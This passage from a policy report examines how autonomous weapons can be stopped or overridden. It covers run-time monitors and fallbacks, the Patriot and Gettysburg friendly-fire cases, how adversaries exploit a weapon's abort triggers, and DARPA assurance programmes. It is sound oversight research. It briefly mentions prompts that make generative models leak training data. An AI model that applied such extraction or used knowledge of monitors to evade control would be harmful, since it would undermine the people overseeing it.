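If the monitor and controls need half a second to react, the munition covers another 20 metres, so the switch must come at least 220 metres before the edge. If the switch comes at 150 metres, the munition is still inside its area and has broken no rule, but it will overshoot the edge by 70 metres even if the fallback works perfectly.

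These figures assume still air. A tailwind of 10 metres a second would carry the munition more than 80 metres further before it finished turning away. Hobbs and colleagues warn that the guarantees come from a mathematical model and no longer hold if the real system differs significantly from it. Engineers can allow for wind and other uncertainties by switching to the fallback earlier, but this interrupts more flights that would have turned back without it.

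The fallback also needs verifying, which is hard if it is sophisticated. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that uses checks made while the system runs instead of proving the fallback safe in advance. In one case study, the method provably prevented collisions within groups of F-16s, even though the neural networks controlling the aircraft sometimes gave unsafe commands.

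### Pulling F-16s out of dives

The US Air Force has used run-time assurance on fighter aircraft since 2014. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, calculates whether an aircraft is about to hit the ground. If so, it rolls the wings level and pulls up. The human pilot is the primary controller, and the software is the fallback.

In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The F-16 fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the instructor, flying nearby, radioed the student to recover at 12,500 feet, again at 11,000 and a third time at 9,000. The radio worked and the instructor had diagnosed the problem correctly, but the unconscious student could not respond. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) took over at about the time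 of the third call and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, says in *Auto GCAS* that it has saved 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives a slightly lower, presumably older count of 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. The laboratory also estimates that the system can prevent 98% of crashes in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. Such crashes account for 75% of F-16 deaths, so the system could in principle prevent nearly three-quarters of those deaths. The F-35 received the technology in 2019, and Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, expects that it will eventually protect more than 3,200 of those aircraft.

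The count of saves is good evidence that an automatic takeover can work, but it doesn't include needless activations or crashes that the system failed to prevent. Air Combat Command, which is responsible for the Air Force's fighters, says one of the design requirements is that the system activate only when necessary to prevent a collision. Pilots can also override it, according to Defence Blog.

Auto GCAS has an easier task than a comparable system on a weapon would have, because the ground is stationary and isn't an adversary, and pulling up rarely endangers anyone. An altitude reading and a terrain map are enough to predict a crash, but no instrument can measure whether a vehicle is a legitimate target.

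### Ten seconds to impact

A person can stop an attack only if detection, communication and decision all fit into the time before impact. Suppose the munition is ten seconds from hitting a vehicle when something goes wrong. The figures are invented, and the link time covers both the video sent to the operator and the command sent back:

| | Operator, normal link | Operator, slow link | Automatic stop |
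|---|---|---|---|
| Time to impact | 10 s | 10 s | 10 s |
| Detecting the problem | 1 s | 1 s | 1 s |
| Radio link | 2 s | 4 s | – |
| Operator's decision | 5 s | 5 s | – |
| Time left to break off | 2 s | 0 s | 9 s |

Even two seconds may not be enough. Two seconds before impact in a vertical dive at 60 metres a second, the munition is 120 metres up, and it needs about that much height to level out if it can pull up at three times the force of gravity. For a five-second dive, the designers would have to have the operator decide before the dive starts or let the munition abort by itself.

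They have to make that choice early. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy paper on military AI, argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system enters service. A commander can lengthen the time budget somewhat, for example by ordering attacks from a greater height, but cannot add a second radio channel during a mission.

Scharre (2016) makes the same point about a self-driving car in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*. A steering wheel and brake add real protection if the car is moving slowly and the driver is attentive, but they give only "the illusion of control" to an inattentive driver in dense traffic at highway speed.

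Switching a system off after it has caused harm can still prevent further harm. Scharre defines a system's damage potential as the damage it could do between the start of a failure and the moment a person corrects it. This depends partly on how fast the weapon attacks, how much ammunition it carries and how far it can travel. It also depends on how many identical weapons are operating, because they share the same software flaws. If a brigade has launched six munitions and the first hits a bus, the operator can't prevent that strike but may have time to recall the other five.

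### What the override offered the Patriot crews

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two allied aircraft and killed three people. Both times, the system allowed its operators to stop the engagement.

Patriot has two main modes. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorises the engagement, and in automatic mode, it fires unless an operator halts the engagement. Operators can also abort a missile in flight in either mode (Hawley 2017, *Patriot Wars*). Hawley is an Army engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years and led the Army's study of the human factors behind the shootdowns.

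The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March. As it began its descent, its flight path matched Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery sent an electronic query to check whether the aircraft was friendly, but received no answer because the Tornado's transponder had a fault that its crew didn't know about. The battery's operators fired in what they believed was self-defence, killing both of the Tornado's crew.

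The British inquiry's report, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (Ministry of Defence, 2004), lists many causes besides the transponder. The classification criteria were based on anti-radiation missiles from around the world and were much too broad for the threat from Iraq. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew had little information about nearby aircraft. The battery also lacked the codes for a second identification system that coalition aircraft used. The inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado when its flight path changed.

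The British Ministry of Defence says the crew had about a minute to decide, but *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) puts it at less than ten seconds. The British figure comes from an inquiry that had the aircraft's data recorder and witness statements. If it is right, the operators had time to use their override but little reason to. The display showed a missile coming straight at them, and the Army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reports that a US investigation found no negligence and concluded that they had followed the rules of engagement.

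Commanders responded by putting launchers on standby. The system could stay in automatic mode, but it could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready status. This was in effect an improvised off switch, and Hawley believes it led to the next accident.

On 2 April, Patriot operators detected what they thought was a ballistic missile near Karbala. In Hawley's account, it was a false track caused by radar interference. An officer at the battalion's command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only to prepare them. The officer did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's own seeker found a US Navy F/A-18, and the interceptor destroyed it, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

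The official summary differs. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports that, according to US Central Command, two batteries and the command centre each mistook the aircraft itself for a missile. Their matching reports made all three more confident, and the centre then ordered the launch of two missiles. In both versions, the people who could have stopped the attack believed the missile was real. If Hawley's version is correct, the officer in charge also did not realise that the order would start an engagement.

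An Army board recommended reprimanding that officer for failing to abort after launch. Hawley thinks the recommendation relied on hindsight and doubts the launch crew knew for certain that they had fired at the F/A-18. Central Command later said no disciplinary action was warranted.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Secretary of Defense, examined Patriot's record in the whole campaign and concluded that the system's "largely automatic" operation suited heavy missile attacks but was poorly suited to a war with 9 engagements of enemy missiles and about 41,000 coalition flights. Batteries could have detected friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very rare error was likely to occur. The panel recommended more operator control and the software, displays and training to support it.

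### When stopping does the damage

A defensive weapon that stops firing leaves the people it protects exposed. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened its defended areas in 2003. The Defense Science Board counted eight definite successes and one probable success, and none of the missiles caused damage or deaths. If commanders had switched the batteries off from the start, they would have prevented the friendly-fire deaths but left troops unprotected against missiles that the coalition feared might carry chemical weapons.

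The Air Force came close to switching Patriot off after the loss of the F/A-18. It forbade Patriot units to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley writes that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a battery to ask, so the order effectively took Patriot out of the fight. No more missiles came, which Hawley puts down to luck. The restriction prevented another mistaken launch, but no attack tested how much it weakened the defence.

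For an aircraft, a complete shutdown can be worse than the original fault. Scharre describes eight F-22 fighters that lost all their onboard computer systems and nearly crashed when they crossed the international date line on their first Pacific deployment. An uncrewed aircraft with engine trouble could glide down safely over a desert but might kill people doing the same over a city. It may therefore need different fallbacks for different places, and in some places none of them will be safe.

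Handing control back to a person is another kind of fallback that can fail. In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors on Air France Flight 447, and the autopilot disengaged. The aircraft was flying normally, and the pilots correctly identified the fault within 11 seconds. They then made a series of errors, stalled the aircraft and crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. Scharre partly blames poor displays and automation that the pilots found hard to understand. The autopilot had stopped as designed, but the crew had to take over without clearly understanding what the aircraft was doing.

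### Making a weapon stop on purpose

An enemy who knows what makes a weapon stop can try to create those conditions. If munitions always return home when they lose their radio link, a cheap jammer can protect an expensive radar truck. If they break off an attack whenever an image looks unfamiliar, the enemy can drape the truck in unusual netting. In both cases the munition behaves safely but does not attack its target.

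A weapon that stops too readily could satisfy the directive's rule that it stop or ask the operator for input, but fail the requirement that weapons function as anticipated against adversaries who adapt.

Keeping the trigger secret helps only for a while, because an enemy can work it out by watching repeated flights. Designers can also make the trigger harder to exploit. The munition might fly out of the jammer's range and repeat its request, or wait for several different signs of trouble before stopping. These measures make unnecessary stops less likely, but they also delay necessary ones.

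An enemy can also exploit a weapon that never stops. For instance, the enemy could place decoys where an attack would hurt the attacker's own forces, and a munition with no abort would strike the decoys anyway. Scharre calls this "behavioral hacking", which means exploiting a system's predictable behaviour without breaking into its software.

### Should software or a person decide?

The case for automatic stopping is strongest when there is little time to act, software can measure the danger directly, and the fallback does little harm. All three were true of the student pilot's F-16. Jamming strengthens the case in war because it cuts the operator off from the system.

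People can use information the system lacks. An operator may know that a school bus follows a certain road each morning, or that friendly aircraft are due back within minutes. A person can also decide whether to act on an alarm, which matters because false alarms can easily outnumber true ones.

These advantages disappear if the person is poorly informed or poorly prepared. Major General Michael Vane, who asked for the Army's study of the Patriot shootdowns, described the operators' job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley concludes that people are very poor at this kind of supervision, and that a system with an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automated. The Army later tested new Patriot software together with a command post meant to improve human control. Hawley reported that crews still made mistaken engagements similar to those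 of 2003. The crews had also been inadequately trained, so it is hard to know whether the new arrangement itself was at fault.

A more recent case also shows that people can fail to carry out a stop command. In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea after its crew mistook the jet for an anti-ship missile. A second missile narrowly missed another jet. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, an account of the Navy's investigation, reports that people on board either ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire. The sailors on watch also did not know that the ship's identification system wasn't working. The investigation held the commanding officer responsible for the decision to fire, but also found many failures in equipment and training.

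CNA (2018), a research organisation that analyses military operations, challenges the widespread belief that human control over the final decision to fire is a cure-all. The Patriot and Gettysburg cases support that criticism, but they do not show that removing people would help, because software using the same faulty identification data could have made the same mistakes faster.

What the weapon does if nobody answers may be more important than who has the authority to stop it. Patriot's two modes differ mainly in this respect:

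| Mode | If the operator does nothing | Cost of acting too late |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic | The system does not fire | An enemy missile may get through |
| Automatic | The system fires | A friendly aircraft may be lost |

Not attacking is usually the better default for a munition hunting radar trucks, because the brigade can look for an escaped truck again the next day, but firing may be the better default for a battery facing a barrage of ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board accepted firing by default under heavy attack but objected to it where many friendly aircraft are flying.

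The default can also differ by type of target. Hawley complains that Patriot's automatic mode was mostly all-or-nothing, with few points where operators could influence an engagement. A more flexible design might fire automatically at fast-falling ballistic missiles but wait for permission before firing at anything that could be an aircraft. This might have saved the Tornado, but not the F/A-18, which the system had classified as a ballistic missile.

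It would also be reasonable to let software or a person stop a weapon but let only a person restart it. That person would have to know exactly what restarting does. At Karbala, a person ordered the launchers back into operation, but the effect of that order depended on a mode the officer had overlooked.

### Failing safely and failing predictably

A system fails safely if its failure harms nobody, and predictably if its users know beforehand what it will do. Auto GCAS usually achieves both, because pilots know the aircraft will roll level and climb.

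A system can also fail predictably without failing safely, or the reverse. Suppose the munition always shuts down its motor and drops after a minute without a radio link. Its operators can predict this precisely, but it might fall on a busy road. Another drone might respond to the same fault by circling on some days and landing on others. If it has never hurt anyone, its failures have been safe so far, but nobody can plan around them.

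Predictability also depends on who is predicting. An engineer who knew that the batteries were in automatic mode could have predicted that the launchers at Karbala would fire when they returned to ready status, but the officer who gave the order did not expect it. For that officer, the failure was neither safe nor predictable, even though the launcher had followed its programming.

Scharre divides operators' control over an autonomous system into the ability to predict what it will do, including when it will fail, and the ability to correct it when it does. The ability to predict is useful even if correction is impossible. Gunners can't recall an artillery shell, for example, but they know roughly where it will land and can keep their own troops away.

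The same knowledge could have helped the Tornado's crew. Their aircraft was following the published procedures for speed and height, but its descent towards base met Patriot's criteria for a missile. The Ministry of Defence found that the Tornado might have taken a different route home if the people who wrote those procedures had considered where the Patriot batteries were and where they were likely to fire.

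## Which research programmes took up these demands, and did the rules cause them?

Five programmes at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, have worked on problems that the directive and the AI principles raise: Assured Autonomy, Competency-Aware Machine Learning (CAML), SAIL-ON, ASIMOV and Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ). The rules clearly shaped only one of them, ASIMOV, which DARPA built around the five principles. AIQ's solicitation, the document that invites researchers to bid, cites the directive in support of work that DARPA had other reasons to fund. The other three programmes began before the principles existed and mostly happened to fit them, although the directive's 2012 version may have influenced Assured Autonomy indirectly.

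### Safety evidence with conditions attached

Engineers often show that a system is safe by writing an assurance case, an argument that supports each safety claim with evidence from design and testing. This is harder for systems that learn. In *Assured Autonomy*, a briefing for prospective bidders, Neema (2017) says engineers can assure the safety of an electronic brake that a driver operates, but not of one that a neural network applies when it recognises an obstacle. More testing is impractical. Neema cites a RAND report's estimate that traditional testing would take 11 billion miles of driving, 500 years and $6 billion.

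DARPA's alternative was "conditional evidence", which supports a safety claim only while certain assumptions hold. The programme had three connected parts:

1. Engineers verify the learning system with new mathematical and simulation methods, and record the assumptions behind their results.
2. Monitors check those assumptions while the system operates.
3. Software re-evaluates the assurance case as the monitors' readings arrive.

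Suppose engineers have evidence that the radar-hunting munition's image recogniser is accurate on pictures that resemble its training data. If snow covers the trucks, a monitor detects that the pictures no longer resemble that data, so the evidence no longer supports the claim that an attack would be safe. That is grounds for the munition to break off the attack or ask its operator. The directive's rule that a system must stop or ask depends on a trigger like this, but the directive does not describe one.

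Neema gave these targets as illustrations and asked bidders to develop their own:

| Target | At the start | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning components in a verified design | None | 1–2 | 2–4 | 4–6 |
| Extra computing load from monitors | – | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Pieces of conditional evidence in an assurance case | – | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Physical trials needed | 10,000–100,000 | A tenth | A hundredth | A thousandth |

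By the end, 10 to 100 physical trials would suffice in place of 10,000 to 100,000. That would be especially valuable for loitering munitions, because every trial that ends in a strike destroys one. But the reduction depends on models and simulations replacing the other trials, and mistakes in these could go unnoticed because there would be so few physical trials to reveal them.

The briefing's example of a test platform was an uncrewed ship. It would first learn to recognise objects at sea while following the international rules for avoiding collisions. Later it would learn the tactics of a vessel trying to escape, and finally how both vessels moved. The first two demonstrations would use simulation, and the last a physical stand-in for the ship.

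DARPA helped to fund Cai and Koutsoukos's rain-detecting monitor for a simulated car. The monitor closely matches the briefing's example and provides the kind of detection the governable principle requires. The experiment tested one monitor in simulation, so it is evidence for the second part of the plan but not for the whole assurance case.

### Machines that report their own competence

CAML aimed to give people useful information about a system before they chose to rely on it. DARPA (2019) gave the example of a rider deciding which vehicle to use. The published extracts of the solicitation, DARPA's *Competency-Aware Machine Learning (CAML)*, describe three steps. The system first records the conditions it has encountered. It then summarises its behaviour in general rules, such as "IF dirt road, THEN drive slowly". Finally, it combines the records and rules into a statement that people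 can understand about what it can do and how well it is likely to perform.

For the munition, such a statement might be that it finds nine out of ten radar trucks on dry ground but has not been tested in snow. A brigade expecting snow could then use a different weapon. This would support the reliable principle by showing whether a planned mission falls within the munition's tested uses. It would also support the directive's requirement that the interface give operators transparent feedback, although that clause concerns the weapon's status and does not expressly require a forecast of success.

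Four companies won contracts worth $20.9 million in total. They were to spend three years on research and one on demonstrations with military platforms. One of them, BAE Systems, developed software called MindfuL with MIT. According to Shephard Media's *DARPA machine-learning programme includes audit software*, BAE announced that the software's first release could detect when a system entered an environment it had not been trained for.

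That capability would help meet the detection requirement in the governable principle, but BAE's announcement is weak evidence that it worked well. To judge the software, a reviewer would need its detection rate, its false-alarm rate and a list of the test environments. A system's estimate of its own success needs similar checking, given how overconfident language models have been.

### Surprises that designers did not choose

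Engineers who test their own system can test it only against surprises they have thought of. In SAIL-ON (Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty), six teams invented surprises, and ten other teams built AI agents, programs that choose actions, without knowing what the surprises would be. *Introduction to open-world AI* (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiments. Ted Senator, SAIL-ON's programme manager at DARPA, is a co-author.

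The agents played games such as Monopoly, Minecraft and Angry Birds, or recognised images and human activities. There was also a separate military test. Researchers sorted the surprises into eight types, which they illustrated with changes to chess. The last column below applies four of them to the invented munition:

| What changes | Example in chess | Possible equivalent for the munition |
|---|---|---|
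| Objects | The board has more columns | The enemy mounts radars on delivery vans |
| Relations between things | Rooks and bishops swap starting positions | Radar trucks park beside clinics instead of in fields |
| Environment | Every third turn, all pieces move forward one square | Snow covers the search area |
| Goals | A player must capture one piece of each type to win | The enemy wants to attract an attack, not avoid one |

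In each trial, a new agent and a conventional "baseline" agent began with the ordinary version of the task. The evaluators introduced the change at a point unknown to the agents, then recorded whether the new agent detected it, how long that took, and how well both agents performed afterwards. They repeated this many times with the change at different points.

A trial counted as a correct detection only if the agent raised its first alarm after the change. An agent that raised alarms constantly would therefore score badly. Two other measures dealt with performance:

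reaction = new agent's score after the change ÷ baseline's score before it

improvement = new agent's score after the change ÷ (new agent's score + baseline's score after the change)

Suppose the baseline agent wins 80% of its games before the change and 30% afterwards, while the new agent wins 60% afterwards. The reaction score is 60 ÷ 80 = 0.75, so the new agent wins three-quarters as often as the baseline did before the change. The improvement score is 60 ÷ (60 + 30), or about 0.67. A score of 0.5 would mean that the two agents won equally often after the change.

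The programme ran from 2019 to 2023 and held three major evaluations. By the end, each agent had to cope with all eight types of change in three domains and in the military test. Holder and colleagues report that how well an agent coped did not directly depend on how accurately it detected the change. Some agents did well because their methods did not rely on whatever had changed. Being able to identify the kind of change did not help agents adapt much either.

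Good performance is therefore poor evidence that a system can detect trouble. A munition might keep hitting radar trucks after the weather changes without detecting that it has left its tested conditions. Its hit rate would stay high, but its designers would have no reason to think it could detect the next change, which might lead it to attack a bus.

SAIL-ON's goal also fits the directive only in part. DARPA wanted agents to notice a change and adapt to it by themselves, with little time or experience. When a weapon cannot keep within its limits, the directive applies the stop-or-ask rule instead of calling for adaptation. If the munition learned in flight to recognise radars on delivery vans, it would do well by SAIL-ON's measures, but it would be attacking a kind of vehicle that no tester had seen it attack. The directive does not forbid learning in flight, but its rules on retesting and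 new approvals are written on the assumption that people can examine a changed weapon before using it. SAIL-ON's detection research is therefore easier to apply to weapons than its research on adaptation.

### Scoring a weapon's ethics

DARPA's *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024) is much closer to the policy. Its teams build a benchmark for autonomous weapons, not the weapons or their software. The benchmark is meant to measure how ethically difficult a mission is and how ready a particular system is to carry it out. DARPA compares the result to technology readiness levels, the scale engineers have used since the 1970s to describe an invention's maturity.

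The teams first divide each of the five principles into things they can observe. DARPA's examples include whether the weapon can disengage, can predict unintended consequences and accounts for a list of places it must not strike. The teams then generate simulated scenes as a camera, laser sensor or radar would record them, and vary the scenes to make them harder. The software under test has to expose some of its intermediate reasoning through "test ports", so evaluators can see more than the final decision.

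DARPA planned two phases of a year each and set these targets for the benchmark:

| Measure | Meaning | Phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Share of scenarios that the benchmark can assess accurately | 80% | 95% |
| Repeatability | Share of trials in which it returns the correct score | 68% | 95% |
| Compactness | Number of inputs in the full benchmark ÷ number in the smallest version that still works | – | To be decided |

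In the solicitation's example, the benchmark gives 30 of 50 similar scenarios the same score, so its repeatability is 60%, below even the first target. But the example counts scores that agree, while the definition counts scores that are correct. A benchmark that gave all 50 scenarios the same wrong score would have a repeatability of 100% by the example's method and 0% by the definition. Small differences between scenarios can also matter ethically. If the commander has banned attacks within 500 metres of a village, moving a truck from 510 metres away to 490 should change the benchmark's score for a decision to attack.

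A larger limitation is that DARPA wants to measure how weapons reason about difficult engagements separately from how well they detect and classify objects. A munition that mistakes a bus for a tank could do well on a test of its reasoning about civilians, proportional force and its commander's intentions, and still kill the passengers. ASIMOV could help reviewers judge whether a weapon applies its limits correctly, but they would need other tests to estimate the risk of an unintended engagement.

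The solicitation's table of examples also misplaces the ability to "disengage or deactivate", listing it under "reliable" when the adopted text puts it under "governable". Each principle gets its own score, so if a team copied this mistake, a good off switch would raise a weapon's score for reliability but not for governability.

By December 2024, DARPA had awarded seven ASIMOV contracts, according to its announcement (DARPA, 2024). One, worth $8 million, went to the Virginia company COVAR.

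### Predicting when an ability will hold

DARPA's Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ) programme addresses a basic weakness of AI testing. A model's score shows how it did on the test questions, but people need to know how it will do on others. DARPA (2024) hypothesises that mathematics, combined with better measurement, can guarantee what an AI system is able to do, and says the guarantees should cover when abilities will or will not appear, and why.

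Researchers work at three levels. They try to predict a model's performance on individual problems, to predict it on whole classes of problem, such as logical reasoning, and to work out which model design suits a given class, ideally before anyone trains the model. Mathematicians develop the methods, and separate teams test them on openly available models.

For individual problems, researchers can hold back some of the test questions, study the model's answers to the rest and predict its score on the held-back questions. DARPA's target is a prediction within 5% of the actual score. If a planning assistant answers 80% of the held-back questions correctly, a successful prediction would be between 76% and 84%.

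This would help the Department follow the reliable principle, which requires testing within defined uses, because a tester who could predict performance across a whole use would not have to try every case in it. But the guarantee would still cover only average performance. An assistant that is right 80% of the time, as predicted, can be wrong about the one question on which an attack depends. The held-back questions also come from the same collection as the others, while an enemy will look for questions outside it.

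SAM Daily's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ)* (2025) records an award to SRI International, a research institute, in May 2025. Kitware's *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (2025) announced a $3.7 million contract that December to develop an evaluation framework. DARPA planned three years of work, so AIQ should still be running. The 5% figure, like those for ASIMOV, is DARPA's target, not a measured result.

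### Caused, justified or happened to fit

A rule caused a programme if DARPA would not have started the programme without the rule, or would have given it a substantially different purpose. A rule justified a programme if officials cited the rule to support work they wanted to do anyway. If neither is true but their aims match, the programme happened to fit the rule.

| Programme | Announced | References to the rules | Most likely relationship |
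|---|---|---|---|
| Assured Autonomy | August 2017 | None in the bidders' briefing | Happened to fit, with possible indirect influence from the 2012 text |
| CAML | January 2019 | None in the published extracts of the solicitation | Happened to fit |
| SAIL-ON | March 2019 | None in the solicitation's technical sections | Happened to fit, in part |
| ASIMOV | January 2024 | The principles throughout, the directive twice | The principles caused its design |
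| AIQ | May 2024 | The directive in two endnotes | The directive justified it |

The AI principles cannot have prompted Assured Autonomy, CAML or SAIL-ON. All three were under way before the Department's advisers proposed the principles in October 2019, and the Department adopted them in February 2020.

Influence could also have run in the opposite direction. DARPA announced CAML nine months before the Defense Innovation Board wrote that AI systems "need to know when they do not know something". In its 2017 announcement of Assured Autonomy, republished by I-Connect007, DARPA said that operators must be able to tell whether a deployed system is working reliably, and that people must be able to take appropriate action if it isn't. The governable principle requires much the same thing. These ideas were therefore circulating in the Pentagon before they became policy, though the resemblance does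 not prove that the Board borrowed from DARPA.

### Did the 2012 text start anything?

The 2012 directive came out before all five programmes, so on timing alone, it could have caused any of them. But in a July 2012 report, four months before the directive, the Defense Science Board had already urged the Department to create test techniques for the special problems of autonomy (summarised in Bornstein, 2015, *DoD Autonomy Roadmap*).

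By March 2015, the Department's autonomy researchers also wanted software that could monitor a system as it ran, predict undesired behaviour and recover from it. Bornstein gives six reasons for the autonomy research, including saving manpower, responding faster and working in harsh environments, but complying with a weapons policy is not one of them. Concern about unpredictable machines may well have led to both the directive and the research, without one causing the other.

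The best case that the 2012 text influenced research rests on a strategy for testing autonomous systems. According to a Department of Defense briefing, a working group of the Department's researchers signed its charter in 2014 and the strategy in 2015. The strategy was meant to guide investment until 2018, and the group planned a research roadmap to fill gaps in what testers could do. In a 2017 presentation to prospective bidders, Neema quoted the strategy's conclusion that existing methods were insufficient.

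If the directive's demand for rigorous testing prompted the strategy, it also contributed to Assured Autonomy. The timing is consistent with this, and the officials responsible for testing knew about the directive. A briefing from the Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E (2016), cited it as the source of the office's role in autonomy. But this evidence is circumstantial, because the same officials also had the July 2012 report, and anyone trying to test a learning system would have had the same difficulty without the directive.

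Neema also quoted the Defense Science Board's *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016), which argued that the Department must trust autonomous systems not to cause "high-regret, unintended consequences". The governable principle also uses the phrase "unintended consequences". A short briefing need not list every relevant policy, so the directive's absence is only weak evidence, but the briefing does show which documents DARPA expected to persuade researchers.

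### What the later solicitations cite

In its solicitation for ASIMOV, DARPA quotes the Department's 2022 Responsible AI pathway, the plan for carrying out the principles, and requires teams to document readiness levels for each of the five principles. The principles caused the programme's design in the sense that the teams would be measuring different things if the Department had adopted different principles.

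It is less certain that the principles are also the reason ASIMOV exists. In the solicitation, DARPA gives other reasons for a benchmark, including the claim that technologies such as Bluetooth needed common standards before they could spread. Even without the principles, DARPA might have funded some way of measuring the ethics of autonomous weapons, perhaps one based on the law of war.

The directive itself had less effect on the design. The solicitation first mentions it as an example of rules that "leave no room for error", although the 2023 glossary allows for some risk of unintended engagements. Teams that relied on that description would set a stricter standard than the Department does. The second mention is more practical, suggesting tests of whether weapons' engagement decisions conform to the directive.

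AIQ's solicitation cites the directive only through links in two endnotes. One supports a sentence about the need to minimise "the probability and consequences of failure", a phrase taken almost unchanged from the directive. The other describes the directive as a structural change that would help "accelerate acquisition and integration of AI technologies". That description is surprising because the directive adds two rounds of approval, although experts told Breaking Defense that the 2023 text would make autonomous weapons easier to develop by clarifying the process.

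DARPA does not mention the five principles or the Responsible AI pathway in AIQ's solicitation. Deleting both endnotes would not change the programme's hypothesis, methods or targets, so it is more accurate to say that the rules justified the programme than that they caused it.

### A duty to set research priorities

Paragraph 2.3.b of the 2023 directive makes the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering responsible for overseeing research priorities for autonomy in weapons, including new methods of verification, validation, testing and evaluation. DARPA is part of the under secretary's organisation, so this duty can cover DARPA's work.

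The paragraph does not require a specific programme, provide money or set a deadline. An under secretary could comply by directing DARPA to start something new or by putting existing projects on a list of priorities. Even a perfect match between the paragraph and a programme is therefore weak evidence that the paragraph led to the programme. The 2023 text also took effect too late to explain why Assured Autonomy, CAML or SAIL-ON began.

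A neighbouring paragraph, 2.3.d, fits ASIMOV better. It requires the under secretary to work with the Department's chief digital and AI officer on "concrete, testable requirements" for the principles. DARPA posted ASIMOV's solicitation exactly a year after the 2023 text took effect, and the programme aimed to turn the same principles into a testable benchmark. The solicitation does not cite the paragraph and the date may be a coincidence, but this is the closest match between a duty in the directive and a DARPA programme.

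Paragraph 2.3.b also covers "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" for autonomy in weapons. Such thresholds could put a number on the glossary's "acceptable levels". ASIMOV's teams are supposed to propose performance thresholds for its readiness levels, but these would apply to ethical performance, not to how often a munition may hit the wrong vehicle. The other four programmes could improve estimates of how a system will behave, but officials would still have to decide how much risk to accept.

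When Horowitz presented the 2023 update to reporters, he said that the directive "does not, does not, cover S&T" (science and technology), which seemed to rule out any connection with research. Breaking Defense reported that even the most advanced autonomous weapons programmes, such as the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, were still experimental at the time.

Horowitz's statement is compatible with paragraph 2.3.b. Horowitz was explaining which projects need approval, and teaching an agent to play Monopoly does not require it. Paragraph 2.3.b assigns an official to oversee research priorities, which the official can do without regulating individual experiments. Horowitz's statement does rule out the strong causal claim that DARPA had to run these programmes because its research would otherwise have broken the rules.

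The directive's influence is easier to see among people who test weapons than among DARPA's scientists. *Autonomous Systems*, from the Office of the Under Secretary of War for Research and Engineering, describes more than ten years of work on testing methods, with workshops in 2015, 2019 and 2022. The Department of Defense's 2025 guide to developmental testing of autonomous systems, the *DTE of AS Guidebook*, lists the directive among the relevant policies. Much of this work also began before 2023, so paragraph 2.3.b partly describes what the Department was already doing.

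### Reasons to fund the work anyway

All five programmes had purposes that would make sense if the directive had never existed.

Assured Autonomy aimed to get autonomous systems into use sooner. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA asks industry to improve machine autonomy for safety-critical aircraft applications* (2017) reported that assurance would promote trust and speed adoption. One possible use was uncrewed aircraft that shared airspace with passenger planes, which does not involve selecting targets.

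CAML focused on teamwork between people and machines. Extracts from its solicitation describe operators wasting effort supervising systems whose abilities they cannot judge. A commander would want to know which drone is likely to succeed in fog even if no rule required the system to provide that information.

DARPA's *Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON)* (2019) argues that military operations are full of new situations and that earlier kinds of AI had failed to handle them. It also classes the programme as basic research and encourages teams to share their results openly. A weapons directive is an unlikely cause of the programme, since basic research is the stage furthest from a weapon.

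For AIQ, DARPA cited researchers' finding that simple prompts could make generative AI models reveal their training data, sometimes thousands of characters at a time. This is a serious problem for a military that might train models on secret documents, but it is a different failure from the unintended engagements the directive was written to prevent.

A later DARPA programme, CLARA, also aims to speed adoption by combining machine learning with automated reasoning. Machine learning alone is hard to explain and verify, which slows its adoption for critical military uses, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA researchers ask industry for high-assurance artificial intelligence (AI) and machine learning*.

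Policy could also have had an influence alongside these motives. Hard-to-verify AI may be slow to enter service partly because rules require verification. If the Department let commanders field untested weapons, there would be less demand for cheaper tests. But safety engineers, commanders and lawyers would still want evidence that a weapon works, so the directive can account for only some of that demand.

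### Has a weapon used the research?

The senior review does not appear to have created a market for DARPA's methods in the years when the first three programmes began. In 2019, a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the review. Weapons exempt from it still needed testing, but no programme office was then waiting for a new monitor or competence report to get a weapon past the three senior officials.

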